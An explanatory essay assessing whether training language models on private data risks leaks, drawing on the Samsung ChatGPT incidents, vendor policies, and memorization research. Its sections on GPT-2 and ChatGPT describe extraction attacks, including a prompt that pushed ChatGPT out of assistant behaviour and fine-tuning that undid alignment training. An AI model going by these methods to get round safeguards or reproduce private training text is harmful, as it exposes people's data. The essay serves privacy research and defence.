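# Memorization and extraction research as an objection to training AI on private data

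## The objection and the Samsung leak

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are trained on large collections of text and sometimes reproduce passages of it word for word. Researchers recovered such passages from OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2021 and from ChatGPT in 2023. Critics of training on private messages and company documents cite this work as evidence that such training would expose secrets. They also often cite an episode at Samsung Electronics that the press reported in 2023 as a leak through ChatGPT.

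### Three incidents in a chip division

Samsung's semiconductor division had blocked ChatGPT for fear of leaks. It lifted the block on 11 March 2023, with a notice telling staff not to enter private information. Three incidents occurred in less than 20 days. *Concerns turned into reality... As soon as Samsung Electronics unlocks ChatGPT* (Jeong, 2023) first reported them in the magazine Economist Korea. One employee got an error in a program that downloads data from an equipment-measurement database, pasted in the whole source code and asked for a fix. Another pasted in code for identifying defective equipment and asked ChatGPT to optimize it. A third used an app to transcribe a phone recording of a meeting, entered the transcript and asked for minutes.

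Samsung capped each prompt at 1,024 bytes, or about 170 English words. It planned to investigate the staff responsible and warned that another incident might end access to ChatGPT on the company network.

Samsung then banned such tools at the end of April or on 1 May (accounts differ), mainly in a different part of the company. Kim (2023), in *Spooked by data leak, Samsung bans use of ChatGPT, other AI tools*, reported that the ban covered the division that makes phones and home appliances, while the chip division only curtailed use. Bloomberg News saw the memo to staff, and The Japan Times (2023) carried its account of Samsung's concerns that text sent to these services is stored on external servers, would be difficult to retrieve and delete, and could be shown to other users. In an internal survey, 65% of respondents had called such tools a security risk. Gordon (2023), in *Samsung threatens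 to fire employees if they leak data to A.I. chatbots*, reported that staff who broke the rules risked dismissal. Samsung soon described the ban as temporary, however.

### How far the text went

When an employee pastes a confidential document into a chatbot, the text reaches the provider's servers. The provider may later add it to a training set, the text a model learns from. A model trained on it may then output it to someone else. Much of the press coverage treated these three steps as a single event, but the Samsung case is evidence only that the text reached the servers.

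Whether any of it entered a training set is unknown. It could have, because OpenAI's terms allowed the company to train on ChatGPT conversations, and Gordon reports that it announced an opt-out mode only in late April, weeks after the incidents. Jeong treats the matter as settled and describes the source code as "learning data" from the moment the employee entered it, but neither Jeong nor the reporters who followed offer evidence that OpenAI trained on these three conversations.

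There is even less evidence that ChatGPT reproduced Samsung's text. Clarke wrote in *ChatGPT leaking Samsung chip secrets is iceberg's tip* that ChatGPT had started sharing Samsung's information and could divulge the contents of the meeting to anyone who asked, but he gave no example of anyone obtaining them that way. CIO Dive more accurately called this possibility a fear. Clarke also got the mechanism wrong. A chatbot does not search other customers' stored conversations for its answers, so the model could not have leaked the text until OpenAI trained a new version on it.

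Stored conversations also leak in other ways. CIO Dive also reported that in March 2023 a software bug showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations and exposed payment details of 1.2% of active paying subscribers. *Position* (2025), a paper arguing that privacy is about more than memorization, cites press reports that Google had indexed ChatGPT conversations and that 370,000 conversations with the chatbot Grok had appeared in Google's search results. These leaks are good reasons to keep secrets out of a chatbot, but they have nothing to do with training.

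### How a conversation becomes training data

*User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025) compared the privacy policies of six US developers and found that all six appear to train on users' chats by default.

OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* confirms that ChatGPT's Free, Plus and Pro plans share conversations for training by default. A user can turn sharing off and keep the chat history, or open a temporary chat, which OpenAI does not train on. Even with sharing off, OpenAI may train on an entire conversation if the user rates a response with a thumbs up or down. It may also use sessions in Daybreak, a program for more sensitive work, to strengthen its safeguards against cyber misuse.

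Anthropic, the developer of Claude, lets each user decide whether it may train on their chats. Under its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), new users choose at sign-up, and existing users had to choose by 8 October 2025 or lose access until they did. If users agree, Anthropic keeps their chats for five years instead of 30 days. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* states that, whatever the user decides, the company may use conversations it flags for safety review to train the models its safeguards team uses. Users can later withdraw permission, but Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?* warns that their data remains in models that have finished training and in training runs that have begun. Samsung complained in 2023 that it could not get its text back from a server, and removing a passage from a trained model is harder because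 there is no file to delete.

Google's Gemini chatbot has a setting called "Keep activity". While it is on, Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* allows the company to train generative models on a user's chats and show some of them to human reviewers. The setting is on by default, according to *Google AI Privacy Settings Guide*, a privacy vendor's blog post (Martisiute, 2026). Google keeps reviewed chats for up to three years even if the user deletes them. When the setting is off, it keeps new chats for 72 hours and does not train on them unless the user sends feedback.

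Business customers get different terms. By default, OpenAI does not train on content from its Business, Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare workspaces, or on what companies send through its API, the interface through which their own software calls a model. The version of Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* for commercial products describes the same exclusion, except for conversations that a customer submits as feedback. Google promises not to train generative models on customer data from Workspace, its office software, without permission.

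Samsung returned to ChatGPT on a business plan of this kind. Its phone and appliance division allowed ChatGPT, Gemini Enterprise and Claude from 12 June 2026, according to Nam (2026), in *Samsung Electronics to introduce ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude in operations*. Nine days later, OpenAI announced ChatGPT Enterprise for all Samsung Electronics employees in Korea and for that division's staff worldwide, in *Samsung Electronics brings ChatGPT and Codex to employees* (2026). By August, one of Samsung's chip businesses, System LSI, was using Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, according to TechRadar's *Samsung thinks Claude Code can help it boost chip design*. Choi Byung-ho of Korea University, quoted by Song (2026) in *We Need ChatGPT and Gemini*, thinks that the security risks remain and that companies have judged the benefits to be worth them.

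Under the enterprise default, Samsung's code never enters a training set, so the reversal does not prove that training on it would have been harmless. The code still travels to an outside server, which was the first worry in the 2023 memo. A developer looking for new training data, or a company that wants to build a model from its own files, still has to answer the objection.

### Tokens, training and memorization

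A language model handles text as tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. Given a run of tokens, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. In next-token training, the developer feeds the model real text, compares its prediction with the token that actually follows, and adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the actual token becomes more probable. For a passage of tokens z₁, z₂, …, zₙ, training pushes down the quantity

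−[log p(z₁) + log p(z₂ | z₁) + … + log p(zₙ | z₁, …, zₙ₋₁)]

where p(z₂ | z₁) is the probability the model gives to the second token after seeing the first. The lower the sum, the more probable the passage. Mostly the model lowers it by picking up grammar, facts and habits of style that serve for many passages at once. Sometimes it does so by encoding the passage itself.

A base model has had only this next-token training, and it continues whatever text it receives. Alignment training turns the base model into an assistant that follows instructions and refuses some requests. A company can also fine-tune a finished model, which means training it further on a smaller collection of text, such as the company's support tickets.

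Memorization is a model's encoding of a specific training passage, which shows up as the model assigning that passage an unusually high probability. Extraction is getting the model to output a memorized passage. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes the usual test. The researcher takes 100 consecutive tokens from the training set, gives the model the first 50, lets it generate 50 more one at a time, and compares the result with the true continuation.

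The probability of each token has to be so high because the chance of producing all 50 is the product of 50 separate probabilities. At 0.5 per token, which is a good guess by ordinary standards, the whole continuation appears about once in 10¹⁵ attempts. At 0.9 it appears about once in 200, and at 0.99 in roughly three attempts out of five. A model rarely reaches that level over a long and unusual passage through ordinary skill at predicting English.

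Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* assures users that models do not store text like a database and cannot consult the original training data after training. Both points are correct, but a model can still memorize text. Although its weights contain no copy of a document that anyone could open and read, they can make the rest of a passage by far the most likely continuation of its opening words.

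However, a model's output can match its training text without memorization. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) gives the example of a capable assistant asked to repeat a passage, which it will copy from the prompt whether or not the passage was in its training set. The paper recommends running the same test on comparable text from outside the training set, which the model cannot have memorized. If the model does equally well on both, the test has measured copying or predictability. A claim that a chatbot has revealed a company's code needs the same check, since a model trained on a lot of public code can write plausible equipment software without having seen Samsung's.

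### The objection in steps

*TRAP* (2026), a paper on reducing leaks from fine-tuned models, states the worry in practical terms. The data that would make a model valuable is often data that "cannot leave the building", such as patient records and hiring files, and so organizations leave it unused. Spelled out, the argument goes like this:

1. Language models memorize some of the text in their training sets.
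2. Outsiders can extract some of that text by querying the model.
3. If the training set contains private text, private text will be among what they extract.
4. No safeguard reliably prevents this.
5. So training on private text is unsafe.

Few researchers would dispute that models memorize some text, but they still debate how much and what kind. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reviews earlier measurements in which extractable memorization rose with model size and with the number of times a passage occurred in the training data. Private passages may therefore differ in how easily they can be extracted, since a meeting transcript may occur once while a confidentiality notice or an email signature may occur thousands of times.

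The main evidence that outsiders can extract training data comes from work on GPT-2 and ChatGPT, in which researchers needed only prompts. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Extracting books from production language models* that extraction remains a risk for newer commercial systems despite their safeguards.

The inference to private text is less certain. GPT-2 learned from public web pages, and a published book is likely to occur in a training set many more times than an internal memo. An outsider would also have to recognize a secret in the output, which is hard without the original to compare. However, the passages extracted from GPT-2 and ChatGPT included contact details, and *TRAP* cites studies in which fine-tuned models leaked personal information at even higher rates. Fine-tuning is closest to what a hospital or a chip maker would do with its files, so those studies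 deserve more weight here than the results on books.

Safeguards differ in reliability. Alignment training teaches a model to decline requests for personal data, and Anthropic lists it as a protection, but researchers got around it in the 2023 work on ChatGPT. Deduplication removes repeated passages before training, and filtering removes or masks sensitive details. OpenAI and Anthropic both describe some filtering. A filter that looks for names and phone numbers would have missed most of Samsung's source code.

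Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion does not quite follow. "Some text" could mean one document in ten or one in a billion, and whether a given rate is safe depends on what the documents are. An average rate is not enough either. *TRAP* cites an audit that tested medical imaging models with membership inference, which guesses whether a given item was in the training set. The guesses were barely better than chance across all patients but almost perfect for some of them. A person deciding whether to hand over a record needs a limit on the risk to that record. Differential privacy is the safeguard that aims to provide this limit, by mathematically bounding how much one unit of data can change the trained model.

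## How training text was extracted from GPT-2 and ChatGPT

*Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020; published 2021) gave the first large demonstration of extraction, using GPT-2, a base model with 1.5 billion weights that OpenAI had trained on 40 GB of text from web pages linked on Reddit. The researchers chose GPT-2 partly to limit harm, since both the model and the pages were already public. They could query the model and see the probability it gave to each token, but they did not use its weights or its training set. They tried to extract any training text they could, rather than particular passages.

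### Sorting 600,000 samples from GPT-2

The researchers began by generating 600,000 samples of 256 tokens each from GPT-2, in three equal batches. For the first batch, GPT-2 generated text without a prompt. For the second, they made the first 20 or so tokens more random so that the samples would begin in more varied ways. For the third, they prompted the model with five to ten tokens of web text from a separate crawl.

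Most of the output was new text, so they next used membership inference to guess which samples came from the training set. The simplest version relies on perplexity, which for a passage z₁, z₂, …, zₙ is

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) [log p(z₁) + log p(z₂ | z₁) + … + log p(zₙ | z₁, …, zₙ₋₁)] )

Training minimizes this quantity, apart from the division by n and the exponential. If the model gives every token a probability of 0.5, the perplexity is 2, and at 0.99 it is about 1.01. Low perplexity should therefore indicate memorized text.

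Selecting samples by low perplexity works badly on its own. Among 100 low-perplexity samples from the first batch, GPT-2 had memorized only 9, and from the second only 3. The model also gives low perplexity to text that anyone could continue, such as the numbers from 1 to 100 or one repeated sentence. So the researchers compared GPT-2's perplexity with a second measure of how predictable the text was. One such measure used zlib, a file-compression program, which shrinks repetitive text to almost nothing but barely shrinks an unusual name or a random string. If GPT-2 predicts a passage almost perfectly but zlib cannot compress it, the passage is not predictable in itself, so it was probably in the training set.

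A smaller version of GPT-2, trained on the same data, serves the same purpose. It also gives high probability to ordinary English but has less capacity to memorize rare passages, so a large gap between the two models' probabilities identifies text that only the larger one has memorized. This worked better than zlib for rare text. Comparisons with two smaller models found 13 and 10 random-looking strings, while zlib found one and otherwise tended to select headlines and licences.

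The researchers ranked three batches of samples by six measures, which gave 18 rankings. They took 100 samples from the top 1,000 of each ranking, searched the web for their text and had OpenAI check all 1,800 against the training set. They confirmed 604 distinct memorized passages. The best combination was samples that began with web text, ranked by the zlib measure, and 67% of those checked were memorized.

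Many of the extracted passages were mundane, including 109 of news, 79 of log files and error reports, and 54 of licences and terms of use. But 32 contained contact details, 16 of them for private individuals. One gave a person's full name, address, email address, phone number and fax number. That person had put the details online as the contact for a software project, so they were not secret, but GPT-2 reproduced them without that context. The model also combined memorized passages. One sample described a real murder from 2013 but named a victim of the 2016 Orlando nightclub shooting as the killer.

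Carlini and colleagues graded the text they extracted by "k-eidetic memorization", a term taken from eidetic, or photographic, memory. A string is k-eidetic memorized if it is extractable and occurs in at most k training documents. A licence that appears on thousands of pages has a large k, so memorizing it raises little concern. At k = 1, they found the usernames of six people in a single chat log and random strings of up to 87 characters.

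These last cases matter most for the objection, because a private message is also likely to appear in only one document. However, k counts documents and ignores repeats within them. Each of the nine random strings that the paper lists occurred between 10 and 311 times in its document, and OpenAI ran through the whole training set about 12 times, so even the rarest string came up about 120 times in training. A password that occurs once in one email is much harder to memorize, and the nine strings are not evidence that GPT-2 would have memorized one.

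### Memorization without overfitting

Many researchers had assumed that a model like GPT-2 could not memorize much, because it did not overfit. A model overfits when it predicts its training text much better than new text. GPT-2's average loss per token, a measure of prediction error that training reduces, was only about 10% lower on its training text than on other text.

However, a model can memorize individual passages with little effect on its average loss. If a model had memorized one passage in a thousand perfectly and learned nothing specific to the other 999, its average loss on the training set would be just 0.1% lower than on new text. That gap would be too small to notice, yet the model could still output the memorized passages word for word. Carlini and colleagues found passages with abnormally low loss in a model whose average loss looked normal, but did not establish why those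 passages were the exceptions. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own files and sees no overfitting has therefore learned little about whether the model will leak a particular document.

### From GPT-2 to ChatGPT

*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) reports that the GPT-2 attack recovered only about 0.00001% of the training set. That figure measures extractable memorization, the memorized text that someone without access to the training set can recover by querying the model. Other researchers had meanwhile found that many models could complete roughly 1% of their training data when given the exact words that preceded it, which is called discoverable memorization. Testing for discoverable memorization requires some of the training text, so it can be done by a developer or by an attacker who already has half of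 a document.

The gap arose mostly because earlier researchers checked outputs by hand with a search engine and missed much of the training text they had recovered, not because strangers' prompts recovered far less. Nasr and colleagues found this by running the GPT-2 method on open models with public training sets and automating the checking. A billion tokens of output from each model yielded between 365,000 and 2.9 million distinct passages of training text. With far more output from one of the models, GPT-Neo 6B, they recovered about 35% of a set of passages already known to be discoverable, along with others that the model had failed to complete when prompted with their true openings.

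The researchers counted text as extracted only if at least 50 consecutive tokens exactly matched training text. To set this threshold, they checked news articles written after the training sets were compiled. Excluding quotations, they found no accidental overlap longer than 25 tokens, and they doubled that number. ChatGPT's training set is secret, so they searched for its outputs in 9 terabytes of web text assembled from four public training sets. This method undercounts extracted text. When they manually searched the web for 494 of ChatGPT's outputs, they found 150, but only 70 were in their collection.

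The chat model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, at first seemed to have memorized almost nothing. Only 0.02% of its output tokens belonged to a matching passage, compared with 0.85% for GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, a related model built to follow instructions but not for conversation. The researchers then found that an unusual prompt made ChatGPT stop acting as an assistant and produce other text, some of it copied from its training data. For $200 in fees, they extracted over 10,000 unique passages, the longest more than 4,000 characters long.

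They also checked 15,000 outputs for personal information and found memorized details in 16.9% of them. These outputs came from an attack on ChatGPT, and ordinary users would have seen far less. The figure is also less reliable than the count of memorized passages, because a name or phone number only had to appear somewhere in the web text, with no 50-token minimum. A common name could match by coincidence, though a full email address would be very unlikely to. The 2025 conference version, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025), counted only phone numbers and email addresses and reported 9.5%.

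### Alignment training as a safeguard

The 2023 paper tested the effect of alignment training. The researchers took the 1,000 longest passages they had extracted, which ChatGPT had certainly memorized, and gave both the chat model and the instruct model each one without its last 50 tokens. The chat model produced the correct ending in 3.5% of cases and the instruct model in 75%.

Alignment training had evidently changed how the model responds to the opening of a passage without removing the passage from the weights. The conversation format that wraps each message may explain part of the difference. Alignment training does protect against accidental leaks, as the 0.02% rate shows, but it does not stop someone who finds a way around it, and it makes leaks harder to detect in advance. A developer who ran the standard test on the finished chatbot would have concluded that it was unusually private,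 although Nasr and colleagues found it the least private model they had studied. Testing the base model would be better, but outsiders usually cannot get access to it. The 75% rate is for passages that the researchers selected knowing ChatGPT had memorized them, so it does not mean that the instruct model can complete three quarters of its training set.

The 2025 version raises the count to 27,171 passages for the same $200. The same kind of attack made Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro output text from 23 training documents but failed on GPT-4. A second technique, which used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to undo the assistant training, worked on GPT-4 too. It raised the share of outputs containing a memorized passage from 1% to about 20% for GPT-4 and from 0.3% to 24% for GPT-3.5. The original attack no longer works on ChatGPT, but Nasr and colleagues expect the second to be harder to block without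 major changes to the fine-tuning service. All these models date from 2023 and 2024, but Ahmed and colleagues still found a risk in the commercial models they tested in August and September 2025.

### How long a match has to be

*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reported that fine-tuned commercial models could reproduce up to 85–90% of a copyrighted book. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, rejects that figure. The figure counts any run of five matching words, and the experiment generated about 100 times as much text as the book contains, so phrases like "two cups on the table" were bound to match somewhere. The prompts also contained detailed plot summaries, which could have given away some of the wording. Cooper, who worked on both ChatGPT papers, accepts that the longest matches, some of them hundreds of words long,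 are real extraction.

*Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, whose lead author is Cooper, measures how often short matches are mistaken for memorization. The experiment tested OLMo 2 32B, a model with a public training set, on 10,000 Wikipedia passages, half from before its training cutoff and half from after. Given 50 tokens, the model reproduced the next 10 for 7.54% of the passages in its training set. The rate for passages it could not have memorized was about 1.84%, so roughly 24% of the apparent extractions were false positives. When the model had to reproduce 50 tokens, it succeeded for 0.74% of the training passages and only one of the 5,000 later ones, which turned out to overlap with the training data.

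Longer matches are stronger evidence of memorization because the probabilities of the tokens multiply. If the wording is fairly predictable and the model has a 0.7 chance of getting each token right, it gets ten in a row right about 3% of the time, but fifty in a row only about twice in 100 million attempts. Requiring a 50-token match therefore removes nearly all the lucky guesses, while a passage memorized at 0.99 per token still passes more than half the time.

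The passages from ChatGPT met the 50-token standard. That standard suits secrets less well, because a password or phone number is much shorter. But the length requirement only serves to rule out coincidence, and a random string can do that in far fewer tokens. A model could not reproduce an 87-character random string just from its knowledge of English.

The same paper found that much memorized text is impractical to extract. By its measure, Llama 3.1 70B has memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but even with the true preceding text as a prompt, only 12.3% of the book would appear reliably within 100,000 attempts. The paper proposes calling a memorized passage extractable only if the model will almost certainly output it within a realistic number of queries. Under that definition, a company could find that a model had memorized a contract and still have little reason to fear that a stranger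 would extract it.

### Leaks without an attacker

People can also run into training text by accident. Carlini and colleagues found a memorized passage among 1,000 GPT-3 samples that OpenAI had published. In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) measured how often three base models with public training sets output at least 50 consecutive tokens of training text. This happened in 0.4–0.9% of outputs when the prompts were everyday sentences, 1.4–2.8% when they were sentences that resembled the training data, and 9.0–13.6% when they were the true openings of training documents.

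With no prompt, the share ranged from 1.9% to 41.4%, depending on the model and the training set. Most of the reproduced text was boilerplate such as licences, code and page templates. But 6.6% of one model's unprompted outputs contained a long passage that occurred only once in its training set, so repetition does not explain all of the memorization.

The figures for everyday sentences are the most relevant to someone worried about a chatbot that trains on conversations, and they are low. But they come from base models, and from test sentences rather than real requests. Alignment training could raise or lower the rate, and Barmina and colleagues warn against applying their results to assistants.

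### From web pages to private messages

The text extracted from GPT-2 and ChatGPT had all been on the public web. Next-token training works the same way on private text, so there is no reason to think a private passage would be safer than a public one that occurred equally often. But most private passages are rarer, so the extraction rates from these studies cannot be applied directly to private data.

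An attacker can use the comparison with zlib to recognize memorized text without access to the training set. The method worked on output from both GPT-2 and ChatGPT. At 67% precision, about a third of the passages an attacker picked out would not be memorized, but that is accurate enough for someone looking for passwords to try.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Training Dialogue Data from Large Language Model based Task Bots*, studied data closer to private messages. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B as a task bot on 8,438 dialogues from a public research dataset, in which users look for restaurants, hotels and trains. At each turn the bot writes a short record of what the user wants, such as an expensive restaurant and then a train from Cambridge to London for two. The researchers tried to recover the training records by generating thousands of candidates, ranking them with an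 improved form of membership inference and keeping the top 100. In the best setting, 42% of the complete records matched the training data, as did up to 76% of the single values inside records, such as a name or a time. When the researchers supplied the beginning of a real record, the best results rose to over 70% for complete records and 100% for single values. Someone who already knows part of a person's travel plans could therefore extract records much more accurately than a stranger.

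Some of these matches may be lucky guesses. The correct records the bot produced without help averaged at most two or three details, and "a train on Friday for two people" would fit somebody's booking whether or not the bot had memorized it. Zhang and colleagues counted a record as correct if it matched any record in the training set. Finding out how many matches were lucky would require a matched comparison with dialogues from outside that set.

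The bot also learned to produce only records and replies, not users' messages, so the experiment could not test whether raw messages leak. The objection is about ordinary next-token training on an archive of chats, where the model learns to predict the messages themselves.

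## Removing repeated text and personal details

The best argument against the objection is that models memorize mainly text that appears many times in their training data, and most private messages appear only once. A developer can lower the risk further by removing repeated text and filtering out personal details.

### How memorization grows with repetition

An early test in the GPT-2 study used one training document in which web addresses occurred different numbers of times. GPT-2 XL, the largest version, reproduced every tested address that occurred 33 times or more.

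Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, generated text from models with 117 million to 1.5 billion weights and counted how often strings from across their whole training sets appeared. On average, a string with ten copies in the training set appeared about 1,000 times as often as a string with one, compared with 10 times as often if models reproduced text in proportion to its frequency. The measured ratio is what would result if the rate grew with roughly the cube of the number of copies, so a second copy would multiply the rate by about eight.

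Doubling the number of passes over the training set roughly tripled the rate, so even a message that occurs only once in an archive is at more risk if the developer trains on it several times.

An attacker also has to recognize the memorized text. Models seldom reproduce rare text, but an attacker can sometimes recognize it when they do. Kandpal and colleagues found that membership inference, which tests whether a string was in the training data, was barely better than chance on average for strings that appeared there once. But when they set the best test to wrongly flag only 0.1% of new text, it still caught 10% of these strings, compared with up to 60% of heavily repeated ones.

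Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, studied discoverable memorization instead, in models from the GPT-Neo family. Each time the number of copies rose tenfold, the share of passages completed rose by about the same number of percentage points. With 150 tokens of context, a model with 2.7 billion weights completed 53.6% of the passages that occurred 100 times. It rarely completed passages with only a few copies, and those that the largest model completed tended to be easy to continue. However, larger models memorized more, and Carlini, Lee and colleagues expect models far larger than those they tested to memorize many passages that occur only a handful of times.

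More recent experiments confirm that repetition matters but show that the number of copies is not enough to predict the risk. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained models on 100 or 500 billion tokens and planted biographies, chats and other passages up to 256 times. A password that occurred once was memorized better in the smaller training set than in the larger one. Models could also forget text planted early in training if it did not appear again. Wei and colleagues therefore advise developers to dilute sensitive text in a large training set and place it early. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own files does the opposite, since the files are a small dataset and come last in training.

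Later training may not erase much memorized text, either. Barmina and colleagues compared a model with a version trained on another 30 billion tokens, two thirds of them Danish. The second version reproduced long passages from the original training set only modestly less often. However, the remaining third of the additional tokens came from that original set, so the model was still being trained on it.

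Fine-tuning weakens the argument from rarity in another way. Lukas, Salem and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models*, fine-tuned GPT-2 on court cases, Enron emails and reviews of healthcare facilities. Personal details that occurred twice as often leaked about twice as often, and some leaked after occurring only once. At that rate, a detail with one copy is about a tenth as likely to leak as a detail with ten copies, whereas on Kandpal's curve it is about a thousandth as likely. The two studies differ in the training and the kind of text, and Lukas and colleagues do not resolve the discrepancy. Rarity is good protection for one message in an enormous general training set, but a company fine-tuning on its own archive should rely on it much less.

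### Deleting the repeats

*Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021) introduced two widely used methods. Exact deduplication deletes runs of 50 tokens that occur more than once. To find them, a program sorts every position in the training set by the text that follows it, which puts identical runs next to each other. Near-duplicate removal gives each document a short fingerprint, designed so that documents with mostly the same wording are likely to match, and keeps one document from each matching group.

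Exact deduplication can greatly reduce how much training text a model reproduces. Kandpal and colleagues generated a million samples from each of two models, one trained on a large set of web pages called C4 and the other on C4 after exact deduplication. The first model reproduced 1,427,212 distinct 400-character strings of training text and the second 68,090, about a twentieth as many. In earlier tests, deduplication had not made the model worse at predicting text. However, the strings that the second model reproduced were almost as easy to recognize as those from the first.

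Carlini and colleagues tested the same pair of models for discoverable memorization. Deduplication lowered the share memorized from 3.6% to 1.2% for passages with fewer than 35 copies in the original C4. It did not help for passages with more than about 100 copies, probably because the program had missed copies with small differences.

Nasr and colleagues found a much smaller benefit when they compared two versions of Pythia 1.4B, an open model trained with and without deduplication. Deduplication cut the estimated number of extractable passages only from 4.37 million to 4.15 million, and the memorized share of the model's output rose from 0.453% to 0.578%. One possible reason is that Pythia's developers removed near-duplicate documents but not repeated passages, so a licence that appeared on many otherwise different pages would remain. They also trained both versions on the same number of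 tokens, so the deduplicated version went over its smaller training set about one and a half times. The two studies counted different things, but one found a 95% reduction and the other found a 5% reduction, so a developer's statement that it deduplicated its data is not very informative without the method.

Deduplication can also miss repeats that don't fit its definition of a repeat. The 87-character string extracted from GPT-2 appeared 10 times in a single document, so a program that only compares documents with each other would not have removed it. A search for repeated 50-token runs would miss a short password that employees mention in a hundred differently worded messages.

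Deduplication also normally keeps one copy of everything. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* warns that it will not remove bank passwords or medical records, and argues that these should never be in training data. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs*, a 2025 survey, found it unclear whether repetition affects code and prose in the same way, which is another uncertainty for a company like Samsung.

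### Which private text repeats

Most messages occur only once, but parts of them repeat. An employee who has sent 5,000 emails with a phone number in the signature has put 5,000 copies of that number in the archive. When people reply to an email, their software often quotes the whole thread, so a message with nine replies can occur ten times. On Kandpal's curve, a model would output that message about 1,000 times as often as one that nobody answered. Deduplication helps with both, but it can miss a signature shorter than 50 tokens if the text around it changes.

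Templates are a subtler problem. The repeated wording of a job offer is harmless, but an attacker can use that wording to prompt the model for the salary, which may occur only once. Lukas and colleagues suspect that regular structure similarly helped the attacker in one of their tests, which involved choosing the right name for a blank from 100 candidates. The attacker succeeded 70% of the time for court cases and 50% for the Enron emails, but only 28% for the reviews, which have less regular structure.

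Shared credentials may be the worst case. A company card number or database password is secret from outsiders, but many insiders share it, rarely in the same words. A developer who wants to remove it therefore has to search for the number or password itself rather than for repeated passages.

### Filtering personal details

The simplest filters search for patterns. A rule can look for ten digits in a row, with or without spaces and hyphens, and mask them. Such a rule is fast and predictable, but it finds only the formats it was written to match, so it would miss a phone number spelled out in words.

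Names and places have no fixed format, so developers use trained detectors for them. *LLM-PBE* (2024), a study of privacy in language models, describes the usual procedure. A model trained on labelled examples marks the names and other details in a text, and the program deletes them or replaces them with a placeholder such as "[NAME]" or a random substitute, such as "John" for "Mike". A random substitute keeps the sentence natural and makes it harder for an attacker who extracts a name to tell whether it is real.

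Even a detector with a low error rate makes many mistakes in a large archive. Suppose a company has a billion messages and 1% of them, or 10 million, contain a phone number. A filter that catches 99% of those misses 100,000. If it also wrongly flags 0.5% of the other 990 million messages, it damages about 5 million harmless ones, or one for every two it correctly cleans. A stricter filter misses fewer phone numbers but damages more harmless messages.

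The model will not memorize most of the 100,000 numbers that remain. But a filter's misses are uneven. If it cannot recognize one employee's unusual way of writing a number, it will miss that number in every signature, leaving the kind of repeated text that models memorize. Deduplication after filtering would remove many of these copies.

Real detectors can do much worse than 99%. Lukas and colleagues cite tests on clinical records in which detectors found 97% of names but only 80% of the numbers that identify care units. At 80%, the filter in the example would miss 2 million messages. Publicly available detectors also do not tag descriptions of someone's appearance. Ordinary facts can identify people when combined, and gender, birth date and postal code together can identify between 63% and 87% of the US population.

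Even so, the same paper contains the best evidence for filtering. An attacker could extract 23% of the personal details from an unprotected GPT-2 Large fine-tuned on court cases. After two detectors had masked 21 categories of detail in the training text, the measured rate was 0%. Filtering made the model moderately worse at predicting new text, with a perplexity of 16, compared with 14 for the unprotected model when the researchers masked the details in its output as well.

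The 0% figure is probably too low, however. The researchers had no hand-labelled list of every personal detail in the court cases, so they used automatic detectors both to remove details and to measure leaks. A detail that the detectors missed in the training text could therefore also go uncounted in the output. Filtering was also much less effective against membership inference, where the test's score fell only from 0.96 to 0.82, with 0.5 being chance. An attacker could often still tell that a document had been in the training set, which is harmful if the training set consists of cancer patients' notes.

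Filters remain hard to evaluate, even with better language models. *When language models remember too much*, from the German research centre RC Trust, reports on an October 2026 talk by the computer scientist Ivan Habernal. He explained that if a language model can name the person in an anonymized text, the anonymization may have failed, or the model may have memorized the original during training. Telling these apart requires text that no model has been trained on, but truly private text is hard to share.

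### Privacy as context

In *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?*, Brown, Lee and colleagues (2022) argue that a better detector of personal details would not solve the problem, because whether information is private depends on who shares it with whom and on what terms. They draw on the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's idea of contextual integrity, under which sharing information violates privacy if it breaks the norms of the setting the information came from. For example, a counsellor may repeat a client's words to emergency services but not to a neighbour.

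In one example, Alice tells Bob that she is getting divorced. Deleting her message does not remove the secret, because Bob replies by asking about custody of her children and later tells Charlie. A filter for personal details could miss both of Bob's messages, since neither needs to contain a phone number or a surname. Alice also cannot protect herself by withholding only her own messages from training. In a real case from the Enron emails, an employee sent a colleague his wife's social security number to arrange insurance. His wife did not work at Enron and had no say over the archive.

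The paper also argues that widely repeated information can still be harmful. More than 300 journalists discussed the Panama Papers, a leak of documents about shell companies, for over a year before publication. If a model had been trained on their emails, the same names would have appeared many times in its training data, in different sentences. Deduplication would have left most of those sentences in place, and a filter for personal details could have removed the names without hiding the investigation.

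Brown and colleagues conclude that developers should train language models only on text that its writers meant for the public. Their argument about filters does not support a conclusion that strong. The conclusion follows if training on a private message is itself a violation, whatever the model outputs, but then evidence about extraction has little bearing on it. If the worry is that the model will reveal secrets, a filter that removes most of them reduces the risk even if it cannot recognize them all.

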